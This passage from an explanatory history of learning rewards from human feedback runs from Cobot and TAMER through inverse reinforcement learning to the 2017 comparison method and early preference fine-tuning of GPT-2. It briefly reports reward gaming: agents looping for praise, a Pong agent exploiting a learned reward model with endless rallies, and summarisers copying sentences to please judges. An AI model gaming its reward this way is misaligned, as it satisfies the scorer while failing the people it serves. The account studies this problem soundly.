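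Cobot had clearly learned what both users liked, yet its average reward fell over the five months, both overall and from these two users. Isbell and colleagues gave two reasons. Users grew tired of things they had enjoyed at first, and they stopped rewarding Cobot once it behaved as they wished. If a user gives +1 for each of the first ten roll calls and nothing for the next ninety, the average drops from 1 to 0.1, although she may like them as much as ever. Isbell and colleagues contrasted such users with the usual "automated and indefatigable reward source". TAMER avoids part of the problem by learning nothing when the trainer gives no feedback, since the trainer may be satisfied, distracted or gone.

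*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) studied the rewards people give in a more controlled setting. Eighteen people played a computer game in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen and pick up, put down or use objects, and the task had about 10,000 possible states. Players used the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie could bake at the end.

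All but one of the players succeeded, but the learning algorithm applied every reward to Sophie's last action, even when the player meant it as a hint about her next one. Fifteen of the eighteen players at some point rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray while it stood on the shelf in front of her. No useful action could have led to that reward, so they must have been trying to tell her what to pick up next. Letting players click on objects may have encouraged them to give hints, although the instructions described the messages as feedback.

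On average, 69.8 percent of the rewards were positive. Most players favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still making many mistakes, which counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial assumption that the positive rewards reflected her progress. Some players said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on punishment because she did not visibly react to it. Unlike Cobot's users, the players gave more rewards per action as the game went on, perhaps because they could see that their teaching worked and were paid for the result.

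People also judge an action by what they have come to expect. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but did not test this. James MacGlashan and his co-authors tested it in 2017 with a virtual dog. People who had watched the dog improve rated the same final performance more favourably than people who had watched the dog get worse.

A fixed reward function cannot represent feedback that depends on how the agent currently behaves. Suppose a trainer's signal is the action's advantage, which is its value minus the value of what the agent usually does. An action worth 6 earns an agent +2 when its usual behaviour is worth 4, but −2 once its usual behaviour is worth 8. MacGlashan and his colleagues based a method called COACH on the advantage. It uses each signal to adjust the current policy and does not store the signal as a permanent fact about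 the task. They used COACH to teach a real robot several behaviours. However, as Christiano and colleagues noted, the agent learned only while a trainer was giving it feedback, so the method could not handle the thousands of hours of play that Atari agents need.

All of these researchers described the problems when they found them. But the Cobot experiment was in 2000, so its findings cannot explain why researchers in the 1980s and 1990s wrote their rewards by hand. The problems also did not make training impossible, since Cobot, Sophie and the Tetris-playing agents all learned from flawed human feedback.

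### How praise can teach an agent to go in circles

The habit of giving mostly positive rewards is especially harmful to an agent that plans ahead. Suppose a trainer guides the cleaning robot to its dock by giving +1 for every step towards it and only −0.5 for every step away. A step forwards followed by a step back earns 0.5, and the robot can repeat the pair indefinitely. Docking ends the run and stops the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) named such loops "positive circuits".

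From three squares away, the direct route earns 1 + γ + γ², where γ is the discount factor. Stepping forwards and backwards forever earns (1 − 0.5γ)/(1 − γ²).

| Discount factor | Direct route | Back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.31 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 25.4 |

Docking is the robot's best option with a discount factor of 0.75, but at 0.9 or more it does better to keep stepping back and forth without docking. This trainer approves of each step forwards and disapproves of each step back, so she has not forgotten a penalty as the designers of the bicycle that rode in circles did. She would not expect her feedback to teach the robot to stay away from its dock.

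The calculation assumes that she keeps giving the same rewards while the robot goes back and forth, but a real trainer might lose patience. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, therefore tested the effect with live trainers. The trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1 to guide an agent through a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Agents with low discount factors did best, and performance collapsed as the factor approached 1. The rewards of 86.6 percent of the trainers contained positive circuits, which are loops that earn the agent a net positive reward. Among the agents with high discount factors, the successful ones had received the most negative reward, which is consistent with punishment breaking up the loops.

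TAMER avoids the loops because it never adds up future rewards. At each step it predicts the trainer's signal for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero. In the example it compares +1 for a step forwards with −0.5 for a step back, so it steps forwards at every square until it docks. Knox and Stone justified ignoring future rewards on the grounds that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads when she approves of it. Her signal also arrives within a few seconds, whereas a food pellet or a point in a game may arrive long after the action that earned it. TAMER therefore only has to work out which of the most recent actions she meant.

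The drawback is that the trainer has to teach every step. If furniture blocks the usual route, an agent that has learned "forwards is good here" cannot find another, whereas an agent that has learned the value of reaching the dock can look for one. Knox and Stone partly solved this problem in the maze by moving the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and letting it treat the rewards that followed as part of the same run. In the robot example with a discount factor of 0.99, docking over and over would earn 100, well above the 25.4 for dithering. With this change, agents that looked far ahead learned successfully from human reward, which Knox and Stone believed had not been done before. The agents did worse when they could update their estimates only for squares near their current position, and large tasks usually require this kind of restriction.

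Earlier researchers had avoided most of these loops without identifying them. The discount factor is rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but Isbell and his co-authors used 0.7 for Cobot, and Thomaz and colleagues used 0.75 for Sophie. Knox and Stone were the first to notice this pattern, and they explained it years after the experiments.

### Exact, cheap and repeatable scores

A program gives the same reward for the same behaviour every time, in any laboratory, and costs almost nothing to run. Isbell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can repeat the Cobot experiment, because it depended on the moods and friendships of a particular community over five months.

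Comparing algorithms takes many training runs because chance affects the result of each one. A researcher who tests two algorithms on seven Atari games, with five runs of each, needs 70 runs. At $25 a run, the computing costs $1,750. If people had to judge every step, their judgements would cost about $28 million at the rate calculated above, and another researcher who wanted to check the result would have to spend the same again.

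The 2017 experiments needed far fewer judgements, but even there human feedback was awkward to study. Christiano and colleagues averaged several training runs when they used simulated judgements computed from the game's true score, but did each task only once with real people. One simulated robot progressed unevenly because a contractor had not kept to the usual schedule. They also measured the success of human feedback mainly by the programmed reward it was meant to replace. Where no such reward existed, as for a robot that learned to do backflips, they could only describe the behaviour and publish videos.

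In games, the score also seemed to capture everything the player wanted. A backgammon player wants to win, and a program can tell who has won. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) observed that the usual objective had worked well for tasks with clear goals, such as games, but that nobody had shown it to be a suitable model of human preferences. The boat that circled in a lagoon showed that a program can score well without achieving the intended goal, but in many popular benchmarks the score matched the goal closely enough that researchers did not worry.

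Isbell and his co-authors complained about irreproducible experiments at the time. The broader claim, that convenient benchmarks drew researchers away from human judgement, is made in hindsight. It is plausible, because a young researcher could publish a better Atari score without recruiting anyone, but no experiment can test it. The influence may also have run the other way, with researchers building benchmarks around rewards they already knew how to program.

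### Who cited Luce

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning researchers did not know that psychologists and economists had methods for turning choices into numbers. Lambert and colleagues describe learning from human feedback as a combination of "once-distanced fields". But Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method "has its roots in revealed preference theory" and that machine learning adopted this theory early on, citing Knox and Stone's 2008 work among other examples.

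Early researchers' citations give some idea of what they were reading. Isbell and colleagues set out to learn the preferences of 254 people, yet none of the nine references in their 2000 manuscript is about utility or choice. The references are a newspaper article and works on reinforcement learning, software agents and online communities.

Knox and Stone drew on different parts of psychology in 2009. They took the word "shaping" from Skinner's work with animals, compared TAMER with the clickers that dog trainers use, and used research on human response times to estimate how long a trainer's signal lags behind the action. Their trainers rated single actions instead of choosing between options, so the link to Samuelson's shoppers is at best indirect. Casper and colleagues may be right that all these methods infer goals from behaviour, which would connect them logically, but the 2009 paper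 gives little sign that Knox and Stone arrived at their method through economics.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues did cite Bradley and Terry, Luce, the psychologist Roger Shepard and Elo's book on chess ratings. But they cited nothing by Thurstone, McFadden or Samuelson, so they connected their work to psychology and statistics but not to economics.

Reference lists show only what authors thought worth citing. Reinforcement learning researchers had long known Luce's formula as softmax, and could use it daily without knowing that psychologists had used it to measure preferences. The separation between the fields was real, but a few papers are not enough to show how widespread it was.

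Not knowing the choice literature probably held researchers back most in tasks of moderate size. For a walking task, McFadden's method could have estimated the weights in the reward from people's choices between recordings, using features the programmer had already coded. It would not have helped with Atari games, where nobody had suitable features, and people would still have been too slow to judge 50 million steps.

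### Where researchers did turn to people

Cobot's designers asked for human rewards because they could not write rules for what would amuse a changing group of chat users. In 2011 Patrick Pilarski and his co-authors had people train the controller of an artificial limb. Knox and Stone explain that programming a reward for the limb would have been impractical because each user wants different behaviour and most users cannot program. In both cases, the only information about success came from people.

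In pole balancing and backgammon, a program can easily detect a fallen pole or a lost game, so a human judge would have added expense and error without telling the agent anything new. This is a better explanation than the cost of 50 million judgements for why early researchers did not use human judgements as the reward, because few agents of the time needed so many. It also explains why Turing's proposal had so little effect on people who knew his work, since they had chosen problems where a program could supply the reward at less expense.

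The time needed for human judgement became the main obstacle when researchers wanted to train large agents on tasks that no program could score. A person could recognise a good backflip but could not watch all of a simulated robot's failed attempts. Even with Luce's and McFadden's work, researchers needed a model that could learn from a few hundred of that person's judgements and apply them to all the behaviour they had not seen.

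## Learning a reward from behaviour and comparisons, 1987 to 2017

McFadden could treat each commute as a separate choice, because taking the bus on Monday hardly affects what a traveller can do on Tuesday. A robot's moves, however, change its later options. If it turns away from its charging dock, the reward for docking may be low, or the robot may be taking a shorter route there. To infer the reward, an observer has to separate a move's immediate reward from what the move makes possible later. The economist John Rust solved this problem in the 1980s, using records from a bus garage.

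### Harold Zurcher's engines

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one, at an average cost of about $8,000. An old engine costs more to run and is more likely to fail on the road, which means towing, repairs and annoyed passengers. The company knew the price of an engine, but nobody had recorded how much Zurcher thought an annoyed passenger cost. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, set out to infer the total running cost, including the cost of annoyed passengers, from ten years of Zurcher's decisions about 104 buses.

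Rust admitted that few people would care about Zurcher's engines. He studied them partly because Zurcher had over 20 years of experience and presumably wanted to keep his job, whereas people in laboratory experiments on risky choice often have little practice and little at stake.

In the simplest theory, Zurcher replaces an engine as soon as it passes a certain mileage. But the engines he replaced had run for anything from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles, so no single threshold fits. Rust assumed that Zurcher also knew things the odometer doesn't show, such as a worrying noise, and represented them with Gumbel noise. The probability of decision i at mileage x is then

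P(i | x) = e^(u(x, i) + γW(x, i)) / Σ e^(u(x, j) + γW(x, j)),

where u is the immediate utility, γ is the discount factor, and W is the expected value of everything that follows if Zurcher continues to choose well. If today's decision has no effect on the future, W is the same for both options and cancels, which leaves McFadden's formula.

Suppose that at some mileage the immediate utility is −1 for keeping the engine and −5 for replacing it. From these utilities alone, McFadden's formula gives replacement a probability of 1.8 percent. But if the discounted future is worth −20 with the old engine and −17 with a new one, the totals are −21 and −22, and the probability is 27 percent. A researcher who ignored the future would see Zurcher replace 27 percent of such engines and conclude that the immediate utility of replacing an engine is only 1 lower than that of keeping it, when the difference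 is actually 4.

The difficulty is that W depends on the costs the researcher is trying to estimate. Rust's program therefore runs one search inside another:

1. Guess the costs.
2. Solve Bellman's equation for those costs, which gives W at every mileage.
3. Calculate how probable Zurcher's recorded decisions are under the formula.
4. Adjust the costs to make the decisions more probable, and go back to step 2.

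Each guess took about four minutes on an IBM personal computer.

Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead, and rejected the hypothesis that he cared only about the current month, though the evidence was not overwhelming. The p-value was 0.053, so if Zurcher had ignored the future, chance would still produce evidence at least this strong about one time in nineteen. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a later replication, resolved discrepancies in how the data had been processed, which changed the estimates modestly and the p-values very little.

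Economists estimate utilities from sequences of decisions so they can predict what people will do in conditions nobody has observed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past sales can't show directly how Danes would respond to a much lower one, but a model of what they want from a car can at least produce a forecast.

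### Inverse reinforcement learning

Rust noted that he was solving the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, because he inferred the objective from the decisions instead of working out the best decisions for a known objective. According to lecture slides from McGill (2024), the engineer Rudolf Kalman had posed a similar problem for control systems in 1964. Ng and Russell brought the inverse problem to reinforcement learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They suggested using the method to teach machines skills by demonstration and to infer the reward that a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising.

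A reward function can guide a machine in situations the demonstrator never met, which a copy of the demonstrator's actions cannot do. It is also often much shorter than the policy it produces. For example, the goal "reach the dock quickly" still applies when the machine is moved to a new room, even though a list of moves from the old room would no longer work.

Ng and Russell also pointed out how little behaviour reveals. Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and V(s) the expected total reward from s onwards under the demonstrator's policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for that policy to be the best one from Bellman's equation. In every state, the demonstrator's action must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would:

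Σ p(s′ | s, demonstrated action) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, any other action) V(s′).

If R(s) is zero everywhere, every V(s) is zero as well, so both sides are zero and the condition holds. This is true whether a robot drives straight to its dock or keeps bumping into a wall, because no action earns more than any other.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule for choosing among rewards that fit the behaviour. One of their methods picks the reward that makes the demonstrated action beat the second-best action by the widest margin. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found two weaknesses in this method in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011). It requires a good estimate of the demonstrator's policy, which is hard to get for states she rarely visits. Also, in some tasks every action has an equally good alternative, so the margin is always zero.

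This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward but performs nearly as well as the expert when judged by that reward. The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. If an expert driver averages one lane change and no collisions per trip, a machine with the same averages gets the same average reward per trip, whatever weights the driver puts on lane changes and collisions.

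*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics as an "inference culture", which tries to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", which tries to act in it. In the driving example, an engineer who wants a machine to drive like the expert doesn't need the weights, but an economist needs them to work out how the expert would respond to a toll for changing lanes.

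### Choosing the least committed explanation

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and his co-authors proposed another way to choose. Their maximum-entropy method also matches the demonstrator's averages, but otherwise assumes as little as possible about her behaviour.

Suppose the cleaning robot can reach its dock by a direct route of three moves or either of two five-move detours. In ten runs it takes the direct route eight times and a detour twice, an average of 3.4 moves. It might use only the left-hand detour, with probability 0.2, or each detour with probability 0.1. Both patterns match the observed average. The method picks the one with the higher entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The entropy is 0.50 with one detour and 0.64 with both, so the method picks the second pattern.

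When each action has a certain result, the pattern with the highest entropy always has the form of Luce's rule, applied to whole routes:

P(route) = e^(total reward of the route) / Σ e^(total reward of each route).

In the example, a reward of −1.04 per move makes the direct route eight times as likely as either detour. A reward of zero can explain any behaviour only if the observer assumes that the agent always acts optimally. It no longer fits once the observer assumes that rewards also determine how often the agent picks each route. Zero reward would then make all three routes equally likely, with an average of 4.33 moves, but the agent favours the direct route.

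The reward is still not fully determined, because shaping rewards of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell described add the same amount to every route from the same starting point and so do not affect the predictions.

Rust's model and the maximum-entropy approach lead to the same choice formula, as Rawat and Rust and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) both explain, but economists and inverse reinforcement learning researchers interpret it differently. If an agent has two actions worth 2 and 1, under Luce's rule it chooses the better one 73 percent of the time, for an average of 1.73. In both theories, the situation is worth ln(e² + e¹) = 2.31, which is 0.58 more. Economists interpret the 0.58 as the average benefit of reasons that the person knows and the researcher doesn't, such as a noise that Zurcher hears in an engine. In inverse reinforcement learning, it is a bonus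 for acting unpredictably. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would want such a bonus.

The method can now handle very large problems. Rawat and Rust cite a model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis explicitly linked inverse reinforcement learning to the older literature by presenting it as a case of preference elicitation, the problem of finding out which outcomes a person prefers and by how much. Earlier studies of customers had mostly dealt with choices between fixed options, but here the person acts in a changing environment. Their method starts with a range of possible reward functions and assumptions about how carefully the person chooses, then uses the observed actions to update the probability of each combination. The result is a probability distribution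 over reward functions, which shows how uncertain the reward remains after the behaviour has been observed.

Because the method allows for mistakes, a machine can do better than the person it learns from. Someone who picks the better of two actions 73 percent of the time still reveals which one she prefers, and a machine that has learned this can pick it every time. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report significant improvements of this sort in their experiments. However, as with careless judges, only the product of reward and care affects the actions, so the observer's initial assumptions have to separate the two.

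### From demonstrations to comparisons

All these methods need someone to demonstrate the task, or at least attempt it. Few people can steer a simulated robot with a dozen joints through a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Around 2011, several groups began developing methods that learn from such comparisons. Christiano and colleagues describe the work of two of these groups as the closest forerunners of their own.

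Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag asked people to compare whole trajectories (runs from start to finish). They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Their tasks either had at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) or were small problems with discrete states.

Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli compared shorter stretches of behaviour in 2012. Their method assumes that the judge has an ideal policy in mind and prefers whichever stretch is closer to it. The ideal policy was again a linear function of hand-coded features. In the experiments, a program replaced the human judge and generated answers from the same statistical model that the method assumed. Good results could therefore show only that the method works if the model is right, not whether the model describes anyone. The method also required the ability to restart the system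 in any state, so that both stretches could begin from the same one.

Johannes Fürnkranz and his co-authors published a more general framework in the same year, for reinforcement learning from preferences in place of numerical rewards.

This early work already had the central idea of fitting a reward to comparisons and training an agent on it. But as with Tetris and TAMER, a programmer still had to decide in advance what the reward could depend on.

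### The algorithm of 2017

Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, the reward model, which takes the agent's observation and action and returns a number. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total that the reward model predicts.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one.
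3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers it has stored.

The reward model therefore changes while the agent is learning from it, and the agent's new behaviour supplies the clips for the next questions.

Each clip is a trajectory segment of one to two seconds, or 25 steps in an Atari game. The person can also call the clips equally good. If she says she can't tell, the program discards the pair. Longer clips gave more information per question but less per second of video. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers used the shortest length at which this no longer slowed people down much.

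To connect the answers with rewards, the program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and puts the totals, R₁ and R₂, into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Training then reduces the loss, which is the sum of −ln P over all the comparisons, where P is the predicted probability of the clip the person chose. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. Minimising this loss makes the recorded answers as probable as possible, as in McFadden's estimates.

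Suppose the reward model predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 for the three steps of one clip, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for the three steps of another. The totals are 2 and 1, so the formula gives the first clip a probability of 0.731 of being chosen. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and −ln 0.269 = 1.31 if she picks the second.

Suppose she picks the first clip. The program raises every prediction in that clip and lowers every prediction in the other, in proportion to the probability it had given to the other choice, 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. If each prediction could change independently, a step size of 0.1 would change each one by 0.027. The totals would become 2.08 and 0.92, and the predicted probability that she picks the first clip would rise to 0.762. The program actually changes the weights of the network, so its predictions also change for similar moments in clips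 that nobody has judged. For example, one answer about a ship that dodges a missile can affect the predicted reward for dodging missiles anywhere on the screen.

A person who prefers one clip to another doesn't say which moment made it better. If they preferred it because the ship dodged, the learned reward also increases for the ship's aimless drifting in the same clip, until other comparisons include clips of drifting without dodging.

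The program differs from this outline in three ways. First, it assumes that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708. The adjustment matters most when the two totals are far apart. If they differ by 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single accidental choice of that clip produces a loss of 10 and can distort the whole model. With the adjustment, the loss is about 3.

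Second, the program usually trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. It rescales their predictions and averages them.

Third, it uses disagreement among the three models to choose which pairs of clips to ask about. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the models' predictions vary most. An answer is probably more informative when the models give the first clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 than when all three agree. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

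The comparisons, like all choices, do not determine the reward's zero or unit, so the program sets the average prediction to zero and fixes the spread. Shifting the average would be risky for the cleaning robot, which stopped docking when every reward rose by 3. But Christiano and colleagues had removed all early endings from their tasks so that the agent could not learn anything from when a run ended. If every run has the same length, adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy.

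### Robots, games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used to score it. They compared agents trained on human answers with agents trained on simulated answers, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, and with agents trained directly on the true reward.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, although progress was less steady. Depending on the task, a human answer ranged from half as useful as a simulated one to equally useful. With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward helped in the same way as shaping, by giving credit to behaviour that usually leads to success. A four-legged robot learned to walk better from human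 answers than from simulated ones, apparently because the human judges were told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons.

| Game | Outcome compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 simulated answers matched it or came close |
| Seaquest | Simulated answers came close in the end, but more slowly |
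| Qbert | The same with simulated answers, but with human ones the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | The agent improved a good deal with simulated answers but never caught up |
| Enduro | Human answers did better than the true score |

In most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer simulated answers. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any score to learn from, but people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking. In Qbert, by contrast, short clips may have been too confusing for people to judge.

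These tests show that people can convey a goal through comparisons, but the researchers had already told them the goal, in instructions that came close to stating the programmed reward. For one robot, the instructions ranked moving to the right first and height second. For a robot arm that had to reach a dot, they explained that being near the dot for half the clip and far away for the other half was worse than staying at a medium distance throughout.

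The backflip better illustrates the method's purpose, because nobody had a reward for it. A simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so they did not have to explain to anyone else what they wanted.

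### Asking while the agent learns

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The most revealing change was to collect all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then learned only from clumsy early play, and the agent soon reached situations the model had not been trained on. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

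The agent found behaviour that scored well with the reward model and badly in the game. This is the same problem as in CoastRunners, except that the reward was learned rather than written by hand. When people keep answering questions during training, they see the endless rally and can rate it lower.

In the robotics tasks, other changes showed the advantages of using clips and comparisons. The reward model learned much less from single frames than from clips. Comparisons also worked much better than fitting the model to each clip's true total reward, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. In the Atari games, where the program cut every reward down to a gain or a loss of 1, neither method was consistently better.

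### Which obstacles this removed

Learning from comparisons mainly saved human time. With two 25-step clips per comparison, 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the 50 million in an Atari run. The comparisons took five hours of human work, whereas judging every step would have taken decades. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of those five hours at $36, compared with $25 for computing, and noted that reducing the number of human answers further would therefore bring little benefit.

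The neural network also removed the need for hand-coded features. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and his co-authors had needed on far simpler tasks, but less than ten times as much human time, because clips are quicker to watch than whole trajectories.

Comparisons also suit the habits of human trainers better than scores do. A trainer whose standards rise over time can still say which of two clips is better. A trainer who likes to encourage the agent can't give it positive rewards throughout the task, because she has to choose one clip over the other.

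The method still depended on the Bradley–Terry formula and assumed that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, a co-inventor of TAMER, questioned that assumption.

### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people judge clips of behaviour by how good the decisions in them are. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In another, a car that was about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because the scrape is penalised and the crash falls outside the clip, but most people would surely prefer the second.

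They measure this by regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain results,

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)],

where V* is the total reward that the best policy would earn from a given state onwards. The probability of preferring a clip follows the same S-shaped curve as before, with lower regret in place of a higher sum.

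In the cleaning robot example, docking earns 10 and any other move earns −1, with no discounting. Both clips start five squares from the dock, where the best policy earns 6. In the first clip, the robot takes two steps towards the dock, to a square where the best policy earns 8. In the second, it takes two steps away, to a square where the best policy earns 4. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will be evenly divided. The regret of the first clip is 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0, and that of the second is 6 − (−2 + 4) = 4, because the robot has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that 98 percent of answers will favour the first clip.

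Knox and colleagues also proved that comparisons based on regret, if there are enough of them, always identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one, while comparisons based on sums of reward may not. One of their counterexamples involves the problem that von Neumann and Morgenstern solved with lotteries. An agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. A judge who never makes mistakes prefers the clip with the win to the safe clip, and the safe clip to the one with the loss. Because her answers only rank the outcomes and don't show how far apart they are, they are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.

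The standard method therefore relies on inconsistency in human judgments to measure the size of rewards, as Thurstone did. A judge who follows the regret model would favour the risky clips exactly when the risk was worth taking, including the one that ended in a loss.

Errors in people's choices don't help determine the arbitrary constant in the reward, which matters in tasks that can end early. Knox and colleagues suspect this is one reason researchers so often make every run the same length.

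### Vans, sheep and dollars

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The subjects learned to drive a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed that slightly. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers excluded anyone who did badly on questions about the task or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

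The average loss on answers held back from fitting was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for sums of rewards and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50, 54 and 57 percent for the answers the subjects actually gave. Regret clearly predicted better than sums of rewards, but neither model predicted single answers well. More direct evidence for regret is that, among pairs whose sums differed by the same amount, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position than it had started from.

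The researchers then fitted rewards to the answers and worked out the best policy for each. With small samples of answers, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often. With large samples, both models always led to one, although the regret model's policies usually earned slightly more. The large samples included extra pairs that the researchers had collected to help the older model. Without these pairs, the older model produced policies worse than driving at random.

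The regret model is harder to use because scoring even one clip requires knowing how well the best policy would do under the reward that is still being learned. Rust faced much the same difficulty with Zurcher's engines. In their test of the model, Knox and colleagues approximated the best policy's performance from a set of policies calculated in advance, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. That second assumption gave up the main advance of 2017. The model also assumes that judges can recognise a good decision, which becomes less likely as the task gets harder.

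People in the two experiments also answered different questions. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. A contractor who obeyed would have preferred the car that had not yet hit the wall. Knox's subjects knew the whole map and could see where the van was going. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or screen design influences which they judge. If so, a designer choosing a formula also has to decide what to ask people.

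## Choice models in the training of language models

Knox's speeding car shows that a short clip can end before the consequences of the actions in it appear. Written answers mostly avoid this problem, because a person can read a whole answer before judging it. Learned rewards are also more necessary for written answers than for games. A game has a built-in score, but nobody knows how to write a program that scores a summary for faithfulness or a letter for tact.

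A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability learned from a large collection of text. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. Developers usually give a single reward for the complete answer.

### Picking the best of four

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million adjustable weights. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles. Human raters read each prompt and picked the best of four answers. In early trials, raters had struggled to give consistent numerical scores. Comparing four answers instead of two yielded more information from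 each reading of the prompt.

The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new last layer that returned one number, r. Ziegler and colleagues fitted it with the exponential form of Luce's rule, applied to four answers. If the four values of r are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the answers' probabilities of being chosen are 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent. Because the method uses Luce's rule, the red-bus problem arises again whenever two of the four answers are nearly the same.

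The language model then learned to maximise

r − β ln(π/ρ),

where π is the probability it now gives the answer, ρ is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer e² (about 7.4) times as likely, the penalty is 2β. Without this penalty, the language model could drift into text unlike anything people had judged, where the reward model's scores mean little.

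After training on 5,000 human choices, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's about 86 percent of the time. The models trained to summarise articles used 60,000 choices and mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and some hired judges seem to have looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy.

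The choices were also noisy. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four answers about 60 percent of the time, while random guessing would produce 25 percent agreement. They agreed with the hired judges 38 percent of the time when judging cheerfulness and 46 percent when judging summaries.

### Pairs and rankings

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) went back to having judges compare two texts at a time in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and supervised the judges more closely. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Judges now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. They fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, as in 2017, but gave each text a single score instead of summing scores over a clip. They set the arbitrary zero of the scale so that summaries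 written by people had an average score of 0.

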